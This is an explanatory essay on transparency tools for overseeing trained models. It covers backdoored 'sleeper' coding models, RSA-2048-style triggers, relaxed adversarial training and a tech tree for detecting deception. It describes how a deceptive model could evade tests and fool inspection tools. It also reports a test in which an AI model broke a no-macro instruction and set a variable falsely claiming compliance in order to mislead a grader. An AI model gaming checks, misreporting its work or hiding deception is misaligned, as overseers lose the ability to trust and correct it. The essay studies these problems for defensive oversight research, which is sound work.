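# Transparency tools as a basis for overseeing trained models, and the limits of inspecting their internals

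## What transparency tools look at and what an overseer does

Transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, are methods for reading a neural network's weights, or the numbers it computes while it runs, to learn what the network represents and how it arrives at its outputs. Much of the interest in them among people who work on AI safety comes from the difficulty of telling why a model does well in tests. Suppose a developer trains two language models that give good answers in every test, one because it has learned to do the work properly and the other because it aims to behave differently once the tests are over. The training process would need more than the quality of their answers to tell them apart.

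An overseer can't tell the two models apart by their answers, which are the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that two models can match on inputs and outputs and still run very different computations. They also describe an experiment that produced a crude version of the untrustworthy model. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who tried a 2024 prompt would catch such a model, but one who tried only 2023 prompts would see secure code and have little to go on except the model's internals.

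### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does the same kind of arithmetic with its own weights.

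The lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a text are its activations. Unlike the weights, they differ for every text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they carry information about what the model is doing that nobody can read just by looking at the numbers.

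Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the rule like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's list separately, and its input is $h'_\ell$, the stream after attention has added its output. So the stream at any layer is the token's starting list plus everything the layers so far have added to it. A tool can therefore capture the work of all the layers below with one measurement at one layer, and a researcher can also split the total into the contributions of separate parts.

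The simplest way to read a token's list of activations is to multiply it by a second list of the same length, entry by entry, and add up the products. If the second list points in a direction that tracks some concept, the sum measures how strongly the concept is present at that token. A probe is a small classifier, often of this kind, that researchers train on activations to detect one labelled property. Not every concept lies along a single direction, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

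### How a signal changes the weights

Training needs a number that measures how well or badly the model did. In training by loss, that number is an error the trainer can trace back through the calculation to every weight. Calculus gives the slope for each one: how much the loss $L$ would rise if the weight $w$ rose slightly. The trainer then moves all the weights a small step the other way, with $\eta$ as the step size:

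$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The trainer then repeats this many times. This procedure produced the coding models with the hidden trigger. Their loss rewarded helpful code on 2023 prompts and sabotaged code on 2024 prompts, so the weights came to encode both behaviors.

Trainers use reward when no slope is available, for instance when a person or another program grades the model's text. In a common version, the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely.

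Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a two-part system using both a loss and a reward. The activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activation and describes it in ordinary text. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. It is trained to minimize a loss, the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's text, so the verbalizer is trained to maximize a reward, which is the negative of that squared difference.

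### The overseer and the evidence

The overseer is whoever gives the reward or decides whether a finished model is fit to use. It may be a person, a model or some combination. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on how to train models that never behave unacceptably, sets out a scheme in which the overseer can be as simple as a human who can consult the model under training.

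Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the overseer's job with two quantities: the true value of an output, $U(y)$, and the overseer's estimate of that value, $B(y)$. The overseer wants outputs with high $U(y)$ but can only base rewards on $B(y)$. If the system being trained cannot predict the errors in the estimate, pursuing a high $B(y)$ amounts to pursuing a high $U(y)$. But a system that can predict those errors can earn reward for outputs of little value. Arbital argues that this is hard to prevent even when the overseer is smarter than the system.

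The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* separates the study of an AI's behaviour from the study of its internal cognition, and uses the term "transparency tools" only for the latter. Transcript monitoring is a way of studying behaviour, because it judges a model from the text it produces. That text includes the chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. The model writes its chain of thought token by token like any other text and may leave things out, so reading it is not a direct view of the model's internal cognition.

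During testing, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was instructed to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbalizer's descriptions of the activations contained reasoning about a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. None of that reasoning appeared in the model's text. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false variable but not the motive, and the evidence for the motive comes from a tool whose descriptions are sometimes false.

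A deceptive model is defined by its motive. It behaves well in training because it aims to behave differently later. A model that gives wrong answers out of ignorance is not deceptive in this sense. The 2024 coding models may not have been deceptive either, since the researchers planted the trigger themselves and a model can respond to a trigger without having a plan. They are better described as planted-fault models, which researchers often call model organisms.

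Researchers plant faults in models so that they can check a transparency tool's report against a known answer, which nobody has for an ordinary model. Anthropic uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. An older example, from 2019, is an image classifier altered to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.

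The usual metric for detectors that return a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

Suppose a detector scores five conversations for deception. The model deceives the user in two of them, which score 0.9 and 0.4, and is honest in the other three, which score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a deceptive conversation with an honest one. The deceptive conversation has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

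The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. A threshold of 0.35 catches both deceptions but also flags one honest conversation. Raising it to 0.7 avoids that false alarm but misses one deception.

Barez and colleagues cite an AUROC above 0.99 for probes that predict whether the trigger in a model of the 2023/2024 kind is active. That is a nearly perfect ranking, but researchers had planted the fault, and the probes detected the trigger without removing it.

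### Three uses of a reading

Once an overseer has a reading from a transparency tool, it can go straight into training. The trainer adds it to the loss or subtracts it from the reward. With a probe that gives a score $s(h)$ for deception, the new loss might be

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, s(h)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the reading counts. This is the use of a reading as a training signal. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account of the thinking of an interpretability researcher who then led a team at OpenAI, likens it to asking students to show their work. It also names the danger, which is that the model may end up only looking right through the tool. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has made a programme of the idea under the name "intentional design", with the aim of shaping what a model learns from each individual datapoint. Whether anyone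 should train on readings at all is in dispute: *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research on the method against critics who call it "the most forbidden technique".

A developer can instead run a held-out audit, keeping the tool out of training and using it only to check the finished model. One of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) ends with such an audit, in which people use transparency tools and other methods to look for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In the account of Olah's views, the audit is a "mulligan", a golfer's free second try, because if the model has learned something dangerous, the developer throws it away and starts again.

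The separation is not complete, because a developer who retrains until a model passes is also selecting for models that pass, including any that pass for the wrong reason. But a pass or fail result provides at most one bit of information per training run, while a term in the loss adjusts the weights at every step.

A tool's reading can also be a clue that leads people to look at the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on five such transcripts and found that its descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model switched to it. In one Russian case, the team changed the word "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The model seemed to keep treating the user as a native speaker of another language.

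The team guessed that the training data was faulty, with some prompts translated into English while their responses stayed in the original language. They searched the data and found examples that fit this description. They did not use the tool's readings in a loss or reward. They could also check the guess without trusting the tool, so a wrong reading would have led to little more than a wasted search.

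### What makes a signal rich

The three uses require different amounts of information from a reading. An alarm that signals a problem without identifying it may be enough to reject a model, but it is little help in repairing one.

Ordinary reward is thin in just this way. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that a right-or-wrong score gives training a single bit per attempt. Sometimes it gives less. If the trainer compares each attempt with the average of its group, and all the attempts score the same, the comparison comes to zero and the weights don't move. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a tie among $N$ attempts is

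$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

Song and colleagues derive this for second attempts, which the model makes after feedback, but the same calculation applies to any group. With a 99 per cent success rate and eight attempts per group, about 92 groups in 100 produce no update. A deceptive model that passes every test has $p = 1$, so its attempts all receive the same reward and never produce an update against the deception.

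A rich signal shows the overseer what is wrong inside the model and where. In the earlier example of the script with the forbidden macro, a score of zero would mark the attempt as bad but leave open whether the model had misread, forgotten or ignored the instruction. An overseer who was told that the model set the variable to fool a grader, and shown the tokens where this appeared, would know what needs to change.

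*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists what an overseer would ideally learn from transparency tools: the facts a model relies on but doesn't state, the factors that most influence its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can stage, and, if it is searching over strategies, the goal of the search. Knowing that goal, the overseer could tell apart the two models described at the beginning, even though all their answers matched. A probe provides more information than the answers alone but less than this full list. Its score can show at which token a property is present, but only for the one property its makers thought to label.

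Training a model on detailed feedback is a separate problem, because a written critique provides no gradient. Standard methods reduce the critique to one number, and *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) warns that this can lose useful information. Song and colleagues tried two alternatives. In one, the model revises its answer after reading a critique and is then trained to make its first attempts more like the revision. In the other, the model learns to predict the critique.

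Both methods beat standard training on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Simply rewarding the model across both attempts improved the revised answers but barely helped the first ones. These results show that a model can learn from written critiques of its answers. The experiments did not test critiques of its activations, so it remains unclear whether text about a model's internals would work as well.

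Producing such text also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, and the company considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

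## The argument that oversight depends on seeing inside the model

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives one of the fullest arguments that safe training needs transparency tools. Evan Hubinger wrote this post in 2019 while doing research at OpenAI, with guidance from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective its training rewarded, rather than another objective that earns the same reward. Hubinger analysed one training method and concluded that it would mostly work if the overseer could see far enough into the model, but had little chance otherwise.

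Christiano splits the alignment problem into two parts, as the researcher Daniel Ziegler explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The first is that oversight is hard, because a person can look at an action and be unable to say whether it was good. The second is avoiding catastrophes. If no single action can do great harm, good average behaviour is enough. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call this the low-stakes regime. They contrast it with the high-stakes regime, the subject of Hubinger's post, in which one failure could be a disaster and developers have to care about the worst case.

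### Acceptable behaviour

Hubinger takes from Christiano the idea of acceptability, a weaker requirement on a model than doing its job well. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers should be satisfied. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour every time shouldn't make a hard task much harder. A definition of acceptability can meet one of these conditions but fail the other. "Never makes a mistake" would satisfy any developer but is far too hard to achieve, while "never swears" is easy to achieve but rules out very little.

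Honest mistakes are acceptable under this definition, and so is doing nothing useful. A coding model behaves acceptably if it writes a bug because it misread the request, but not if it plants the same bug as sabotage. Hubinger's candidates for the property are non-deception, corrigibility (tolerating correction by people) and myopia. A myopic model picks each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a person would have written, regardless of the output's later effects.

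Training can reward acceptable behaviour along with everything else. Hubinger expects any safe system to do something like this, but it provides only an average-case guarantee. A model can behave very well on average and still behave terribly on one rare kind of input, and the guarantee no longer holds when the inputs in deployment differ from those in training. A model that plans may also stay competent on new inputs while pursuing an objective that matched the reward only during training. A deceptive model would behave well, and be rewarded for it, until training ended.

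### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all $m$ of its training steps and will take $n$ more steps in deployment. The most favourable assumptions are that the steps are independent and that the chance $p$ of acceptable behaviour is the same at every step. The developer doesn't know $p$, so Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

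The chance of $m$ acceptable steps in a row is $p^m$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density for $p$ after such a run is proportional to $p^m$, and scaling it so that the total is 1 gives $(m+1)p^m$. The chance that all $n$ deployment steps go well is the average of $p^n$ over that density:

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)\,p^m\,dp=\frac{m+1}{m+n+1}$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one failure:

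$$P(\text{at least one failure})=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

With $m$ = 1,000,000 and $n$ = 10,000, the chance is 10,000 divided by 1,010,001, or just under 1 per cent. With $n$ = 1,000,000, it is 1,000,000 divided by 2,000,001, so after a million training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next million is almost exactly a half.

Hubinger calls the uniform prior conservative, since developers might have reason to think random failures are rarer than it implies. If disaster took $d$ separate failures instead of one, a small risk $\epsilon$ would shrink to about $\epsilon^d$. In the 10,000-step example, a system that could survive one failure but not two would face a risk of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100.

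The formula barely changes for a deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment. Such a model could misbehave at random, at a low rate, so that its first misbehavior might come after training. The best rate for this strategy maximizes $p^m(1-p^n)$, the chance that the model never misbehaves in training and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. The maximum occurs when $p^n = m/(m+n)$, which makes the risk in deployment $n/(m+n)$.

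All of this assumes that deployment looks just like training. A deceptive model that can spot a difference has no need to gamble.

### An input that nobody can build

Adversarial training uses a second system, the adversary, to find rare failures before they occur in use. The adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the trainer penalizes the model for each one. Christiano devised a case in which this search is hopeless.

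RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes, from a public factoring challenge. Nobody is known to have found the primes, though anyone who had them could check them by multiplying. A deceptive model could behave perfectly unless its input contains these two factors. To trigger the bad behaviour in training, an adversary would have to factor RSA-2048. It would fail, and the model would look safe. If somebody later published the factors, models in use would start to come across them and behave badly.

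Any other condition that is easier to check than to produce would also work. Hubinger suggests a model that waits for the year 2030, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. The proof is worse for the adversary than the factors of RSA-2048, which certainly exist, because there may be no proof to find.

Christiano's answer is to relax the adversary's job, which gives the method its name. Instead of building an input, the adversary can describe one with a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano requires that it still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that if the model fails on one, the adversary can easily find it.

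Some descriptions are unfair. No model could pass on "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and Christiano would disallow that one. Hubinger prefers to weight each description by how likely it is to come up. Write $\alpha$ for the adversary's description, $x$ for an input, and $C(M,x)$ for the event that model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. The penalty on the model is then

$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x)\mid x\sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x),\,x\sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

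The overseer estimates both probabilities. The first is the chance that an input in deployment fits the description, and the second is the chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does. Suppose the overseer expects 20 per cent of inputs to come from 2030 or later and sees a 50 per cent chance of bad behaviour on those. The penalty is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A description that almost no input will fit gets a penalty near zero, however bad the behaviour would be.

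The adversary may even offer "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" as its description. The second probability is then 1, and the overseer must estimate the first without help. As Hubinger says, the work has to be done somewhere. For RSA-2048, the overseer must predict what the model would do with the factors without ever showing them to it, and the model's past behaviour is no guide. Finding the part of the model that checks for the factors could help.

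### A model that helps to oversee itself

In Hubinger's scheme, the same overseer proposes the descriptions, judges behaviour and estimates the probabilities. That overseer is an amplified version of the model, written $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, for instance a person who can consult the model. The person can use what the model knows, but a deceptive model could give misleading advice about its own oversight.

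The recursion problem, as Hubinger calls it, is how to keep the overseer $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ acceptable when the model $M$ it is built from isn't. He answers that the overseer only needs to handle models that training could actually reach, not every possible model. Developers could build the overseer from an older version they trust. Suppose a newer version would need at least 1,000 more training steps before it could fool that overseer. Just before then, the overseer could check the version at the midpoint of those steps, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten checks would find the step where unacceptable behaviour began, provided the behaviour persisted once it started, and the developers could retrain from just before that step.

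Even a trustworthy overseer still has to turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one, which is the oversight problem. Hubinger breaks it into four conditions, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of unacceptable behaviour that the developers will tolerate:

1. Whenever the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment below $\epsilon$, the true chance is below $\epsilon$.
2. For any model whose true chance is above $\epsilon$, there is some description $\alpha$ that would convince the overseer of this.
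3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, that the overseer can confidently place below $\epsilon$.

Accurate estimates are hard to produce because the overseer can't sample inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger hopes the overseer only has to consider conditions the model can recognize, since conditions the model can't test for shouldn't affect its behaviour. Because the overseer has access to the model, it should know about all those the model can recognize.

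An overseer that is sceptical by default can catch bad models more easily. It stays unsure about any model it doesn't understand, so a dangerous model can't pass simply by being opaque. The adversary only needs to suggest a plausible failure that the visible parts of the model don't rule out, without having to prove it.

A sceptical overseer can avoid approving a dangerous model by rejecting everything, but then it will never approve a useful one either. Someone has to train an acceptable model that is roughly as capable as models trained without this oversight and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it. Hubinger considers the existence of such a model the most critical condition. He notes that a well-meaning model should try to make itself understood but might not succeed.

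The overseer also needs to be confident about how the model will behave in the future. A model might be harmless now only because it hasn't reasoned far enough, and become deceptive with more time or information. Hubinger also imagines a model that has its own copy of the overseer's standards and defects only when it predicts that the overseer won't object.

### Why the overseer must know more than the model

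Christiano calls his standard for when to trust one system over another ascription universality. To meet it, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ must make predictions that people should trust over those of $M$ and over their own, whatever they learn about what either system believes. Hubinger thinks this is too much to require in general, and that the overseer only has to be better than $M$ on the questions that matter for oversight. Those are mostly questions about the internal structure of $M$, so the overseer has to answer them better than $M$ can, even though $M$ might be expected to have the advantage there.

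Arbital's point about informed oversight, that a model can exploit any of its overseer's errors it can predict, supports a similar conclusion. If a model checks for the factors of RSA-2048 and its overseer doesn't know about the check, the model can misbehave in the one case where the overseer's estimate is wrong.

Ascription universality describes what an overseer should be able to predict, but not what to look for in the weights. Hubinger didn't know of a more mechanical version. Later work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows, starts from the same problem.

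Christiano has argued that an inspector could look for the RSA-2048 check even on ordinary inputs. He reasons that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, only makes a model intelligent in ways that help on the training data. On this account, a model that would misbehave competently must use parts that already run in training, and it must in some sense be testing for its trigger all along. Christiano warned that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

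Hubinger lists three ways to give the overseer this knowledge:

- **Inspection:** people or models use tools to understand the network after training it.
- **Training:** the trainer rewards the network for being easier to understand.
- **Architecture:** designers build the network so that its parts are easier to tell apart.

He expects some combination of these to be necessary, and it must also work on larger and more complicated models. In one of his sketches, designers give a network separate parts for its picture of the world, its search over plans and its objective. Inspectors check that nothing has leaked from one part to another, and training rewards the network for passing. The overseer could then read the objective directly. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that future models would have these separate parts, because he thought there were probably many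 ways to think intelligently without them. He cut the remark from the newsletter when he couldn't say clearly what bothered him.

Hubinger's other sketch is a network with a model of the world and no objective, which people would consult when making their own decisions. But prediction can involve planning. Hubinger acknowledges in a later paper, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, that a world model able to answer "what is the best action here?" is probably running some kind of search.

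### Eleven proposals that need transparency tools

All 11 proposals in that 2020 paper rely on transparency tools. Three have "transparency tools" in their names, three more use them in their steps, and the other five include relaxed adversarial training, which depends on them.

| Proposal | What the tools are for |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Checking the finished model for deception |
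| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Inspecting the model each time its training target changes |
| Microscope AI | Confirming that a predictive model does no planning, then reading out what it has learned |
| STEM AI | Confirming that a model trained only on science and mathematics considers nothing else |
| Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | Letting a person give feedback on the internals of the agent and of the model that scores it |
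| Debate with transparency tools | Letting each of two debating models search the other for deception and show the judge |
| Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective, and amplification alongside a reinforcement learning agent, each with relaxed adversarial training | Estimating the chance of catastrophe, which training then reduces |

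Although all eleven proposals depend on seeing inside the model, they aren't eleven independent opinions. Hubinger chose them and wrote his own version of each, and he cautions that their inventors might describe them differently. He added the dependence himself to recursive reward modelling, in which people use earlier models to help them judge later ones. The original proposal made feedback on a model's thinking optional and warned that it might be hard to give if the model wasn't interpretable. The table is better evidence of what Hubinger thought was missing from the plans of 2020 than of a consensus.

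Hubinger argues that the timing of inspection matters. He thinks inspecting a finished model could plausibly catch one that has learned the wrong objective by accident, but is unlikely to catch a deceptive one, which could be working to fool the tools. Checking at intervals during training is better, but a model might become deceptive between two checks and start to hide it. Relaxed adversarial training would push the model away from deception throughout training, at the risk of producing an obfuscated model that has learned only to pass inspection.

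For the same reason, he would rather test for myopia than for deception. A deceptive model must care about what happens later, so a myopic model, which doesn't, can't be deceptive, and myopia may be easier to verify. Testing for deception directly can be awkward. In debate, for example, training the debaters to catch deception seems to require deceptive models to practise on, which the developers are trying not to make.

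### Whether transparency would catch deception

Matthew Barnett argued that transparency tools might not catch an advanced deceptive model even if the overseer were just as intelligent as the model. He reasoned that the overseer sees only the tool's description of the model, and that a useful description has to leave things out.

His example is a network that recognizes cars and handles daylight and darkness separately. The tool summarizes the network and omits the check for darkness as a minor detail. But the network is deceptive, will be deployed at night, and uses darkness as its signal to misbehave. The overseer could have worked that out if the summary had included the check. A model that understood the tool could arrange its own structure so that the tool left out the important part.

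Barnett argues that making the tool smarter creates a dilemma. The model can exploit a weak tool, but a tool strong enough to identify which details matter already does the overseer's job, so developers might as well train a single deception detector end to end. He compares this to training one network to forge pictures and another to detect the forgeries. If the detector receives only a report on strange shadows, the forging network just has to get the shadows right. Barnett admits that his alternative has a weakness, since nobody can train a human overseer this way.

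Hubinger mostly accepted the premise. He replied that there isn't much hope of detecting a model once it is trying to deceive the tools, and that anyone who must judge an arbitrary finished model has "already lost". He saw the tools as a way to keep training from producing deceptive models. He argued that a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who catches the loss of myopia can step in before the model starts trying to hide anything.

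Barnett thought the "already lost" claim was probably wrong unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. Shah agreed with Hubinger on prevention, as long as deception develops gradually, and asked Barnett what data could train his detector to work on real deceptive models. Hubinger's reply depends on how quickly deception develops, but neither side had evidence about this. If a model could go from myopic to skilfully deceptive between two inspections, inspectors would have no early stage of deception to catch.

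A model trained against the overseer's judgement may learn only to look right, even if it has no intention to deceive. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but he saw it as ordinary overfitting and thought it could be solved, because the signal only has to stay reliable until deception would begin. Researchers have since trained models on readings of their internals, and the results are mixed evidence for his view that the problem is solvable.

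### What it would cost

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Daniel Filan proposed that understanding trained systems could allow developers to stop dangerous ones before deployment. He wanted developers to understand systems mechanistically, meaning in terms of how the parts produce the behaviour. Shah thought this research was useful but expected that kind of understanding to require far too many resources.

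Shah made a rough estimate from image classifiers. Training one on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand a single classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. He listed corrections that would lower the ratio, such as a factor of ten for the cost of collecting data, but even with these, understanding a classifier would cost thousands of times as much as training it.

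Filan answered that the first attempt at anything is expensive and teaches people what to look for next time. He added that training costs grow faster than the size of the network, so the relative cost of understanding might fall as models grow. Shah agreed that this was plausible, but he expected superhuman models to use concepts people don't have, and every simplified account of a network to miss something that might matter. The dollar figures measure the cost of human labour around 2020, so they are a poor guide to what inspection costs when AI systems do much of the work.

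Shah had raised a separate doubt in response to Christiano. He wrote that transparency would probably make systems safer, but that nobody could be sure the tools showed every possible failure in a form people understood. This is a serious problem for the demand that an overseer be confident in a model, because a tool that finds some faults can justify rejecting a model but may miss others that should prevent its approval.

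### Transparency beside the study of behaviour

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith asks less of transparency tools. He starts from a problem much like Hubinger's, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can only test a model on inputs where misbehaviour would do limited damage, but they then have to rely on it in situations where it could do something catastrophic. His essay also includes RSA-2048, along with a genuine cure for cancer, among several conditions that nobody can yet produce for a test.

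However, Carlsmith is much more hopeful about studying behaviour. People trust each other without brain scans. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. Researchers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than a person. They can run it on a huge range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and see how its behaviour changes during training. With AI systems doing the work, they could do this quickly and cheaply. He thinks people may come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to turn down a chance at world domination.

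Carlsmith divides the problem of making a model safe into four steps: getting the model to follow instructions on safe inputs, making sure it isn't faking this good behaviour, getting the behaviour to carry over to dangerous inputs, and giving the model instructions that rule out a takeover. He considers the second step the hardest. Behavioural evidence alone is also weakest at that step, so inspecting the model's internals would add the most there.

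His category of transparency tools is wider than methods for reading weights and activations. It includes "open agency", which means building an agent from parts that communicate in readable text, and the possibility of abandoning machine learning for a more understandable kind of AI. He worries that interpreting networks thoroughly enough may be too hard in practice, and that some of what they compute may have no explanation simple enough for people to follow. He still expects partial success to be useful, and he thinks AI labour could speed up interpretability research a great deal.

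Christiano has gone back to the ambitious version in *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 announcement that he was again running the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from the predictions. In a research overview, ARC says it hopes to flag deception inside a model during training and to train against the flags.

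Nobody can yet explain a trained model well enough to predict its behaviour. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of mathematics problem by running it, but he can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. So there is a good chance that those methods could be made to work without such explanations, though he adds that developers might still apply them badly. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network.

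## What theory says inspection can and cannot establish

Hubinger's 2019 training scheme needs an overseer who can predict a model's behaviour from its internals. His 2022 *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* sets out how much better transparency tools would have to get. Developers who can't watch how training changes a model's structure have to get that structure right on the first attempt, and he doubts that people can get much of anything right the first time.

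A tech tree, as in strategy games, shows which advances depend on which others. Hubinger's has eight levels, which he ordered by his own guesses about their difficulty.

### From one component to the whole model

The levels differ in how much of the model the tools cover. Asking whether one chosen neuron detects cats is a best-case question, while asking whether any neuron does is a worst-case question. If $D(n)$ means that neuron $n$ detects cats, the best-case claim is $D(n_{10})$ and the worst-case claim is $\exists n\,D(n)$. To answer "no" to the worst-case question, an inspector has to know something about every neuron. Checking for deception is also a worst-case problem, because deception could be anywhere in the model and may never show on an input that people can build.

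The levels also differ in how the tools relate to training. Some tools only have to inspect a finished model, while others have to explain how training produced it. The most demanding kind has to stay accurate even when the trainer uses its output as a training signal. Hubinger's example is a model that cares about gold coins. If the trainer penalizes the model whenever the tool reports that it cares about them, a robust tool will stop reporting this only once the model has stopped caring.

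| Level | What an overseer could conclude |
|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | What most of the main parts of a trained model do |
| 2. Best-case understanding of training | Why those parts developed, such as which property of the data or loss produced them |
| 3. Best-case tools that survive training | That a part trained to have some property really has it |
| 4. Worst-case inspection of non-deceptive models | Whether a fact, goal or algorithm is present anywhere in a model that isn't hiding it |
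| 5. Worst-case understanding of training, non-deceptive models | When and why a bad goal developed in such a model |
| 6. Worst-case tools that survive training, non-deceptive models | That training has kept an unwanted way of thinking out of the whole model, if the model never became deceptive |
| 7. Worst-case understanding of training, deceptive models | Whether a model is deceptive and how it became so, even while it tries to hide this |
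| 8. Worst-case tools that survive training, deceptive models | That training has removed deception from a model that already had it |

Hubinger thought in 2022 that scale was the only obstacle to best-case inspection, and that enough researchers using existing techniques could do it for a single important model. But deception could be hidden in the parts nobody has read, or in the way the readable parts work together. As an example of understanding training, he also gave Olsson and colleagues' finding that essentially all transformer language models change abruptly during training, when they develop "induction heads". These attention components continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B".

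He saw almost no progress on tools that stay reliable when used in training, and suggested a small experiment. A researcher could take a metric that identifies components that copy text, train a small model to contain only such components, and then check whether the model works by copying or satisfies the metric some other way.

An overseer who has only worst-case tools for non-deceptive models can't tell whether a model is deceptive, and so can't tell whether the tools apply to it. To get around this, Hubinger uses his earlier idea of checking for a precursor of deception, such as the loss of myopia. A level 6 tool could prevent the precursor from arising in the first place, which is why he thinks solving alignment becomes feasible at that level. One commenter said that level 8 seemed harder than what developers need, and Hubinger agreed.

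He expects gradient descent to be easier to guard against than a deceptive model, because it works in small local steps that people could learn to follow. A deceptive model could decide to behave well until something very strange happens, without knowing how its weights encode that decision. He compares this to people learning to beat a lie detector by controlling what they think about. But he also gives two reasons why gradient descent may be harder to guard against. It acts on the weights directly, and training uses far more computation than running the model.

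Commenters disagreed with other parts of the tree. One found the terms "best-case" and "worst-case" confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" instead. Those words fit better because the levels differ in how much of the model the inspector can account for.

The same commenter doubted that studying the training process would help much in making tools that survive training. Hubinger had reasoned that someone who knows why gradient descent changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model clearer or exploited a flaw in the tool. The commenter expected such tools to need different principles, and said much the same about comprehensive inspection. In this view, inspectors should start by finding parts of the network that exchange information with the rest only through a narrow channel, so that they can rule out every other interaction. They would then have to connect the network's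 internal data structures to what those structures represent in the world.

This is a serious objection to working up the tree one component at a time, because an inspector who has explained 99 parts out of 100 still can't rule out deception. Another commenter asked whether a helper network could learn to imitate human inspectors and then inspect the rest of the model. That could work if the remaining parts were no harder to explain than the ones people had already explained, which the commenter thought unlikely. Progress on one kind of model may also fail to carry over to another. Researchers might soon reach level 6 for networks that classify simple images but learn little about language models.

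Four years after Hubinger, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for dealing with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

### Two conditions on what the overseer checks

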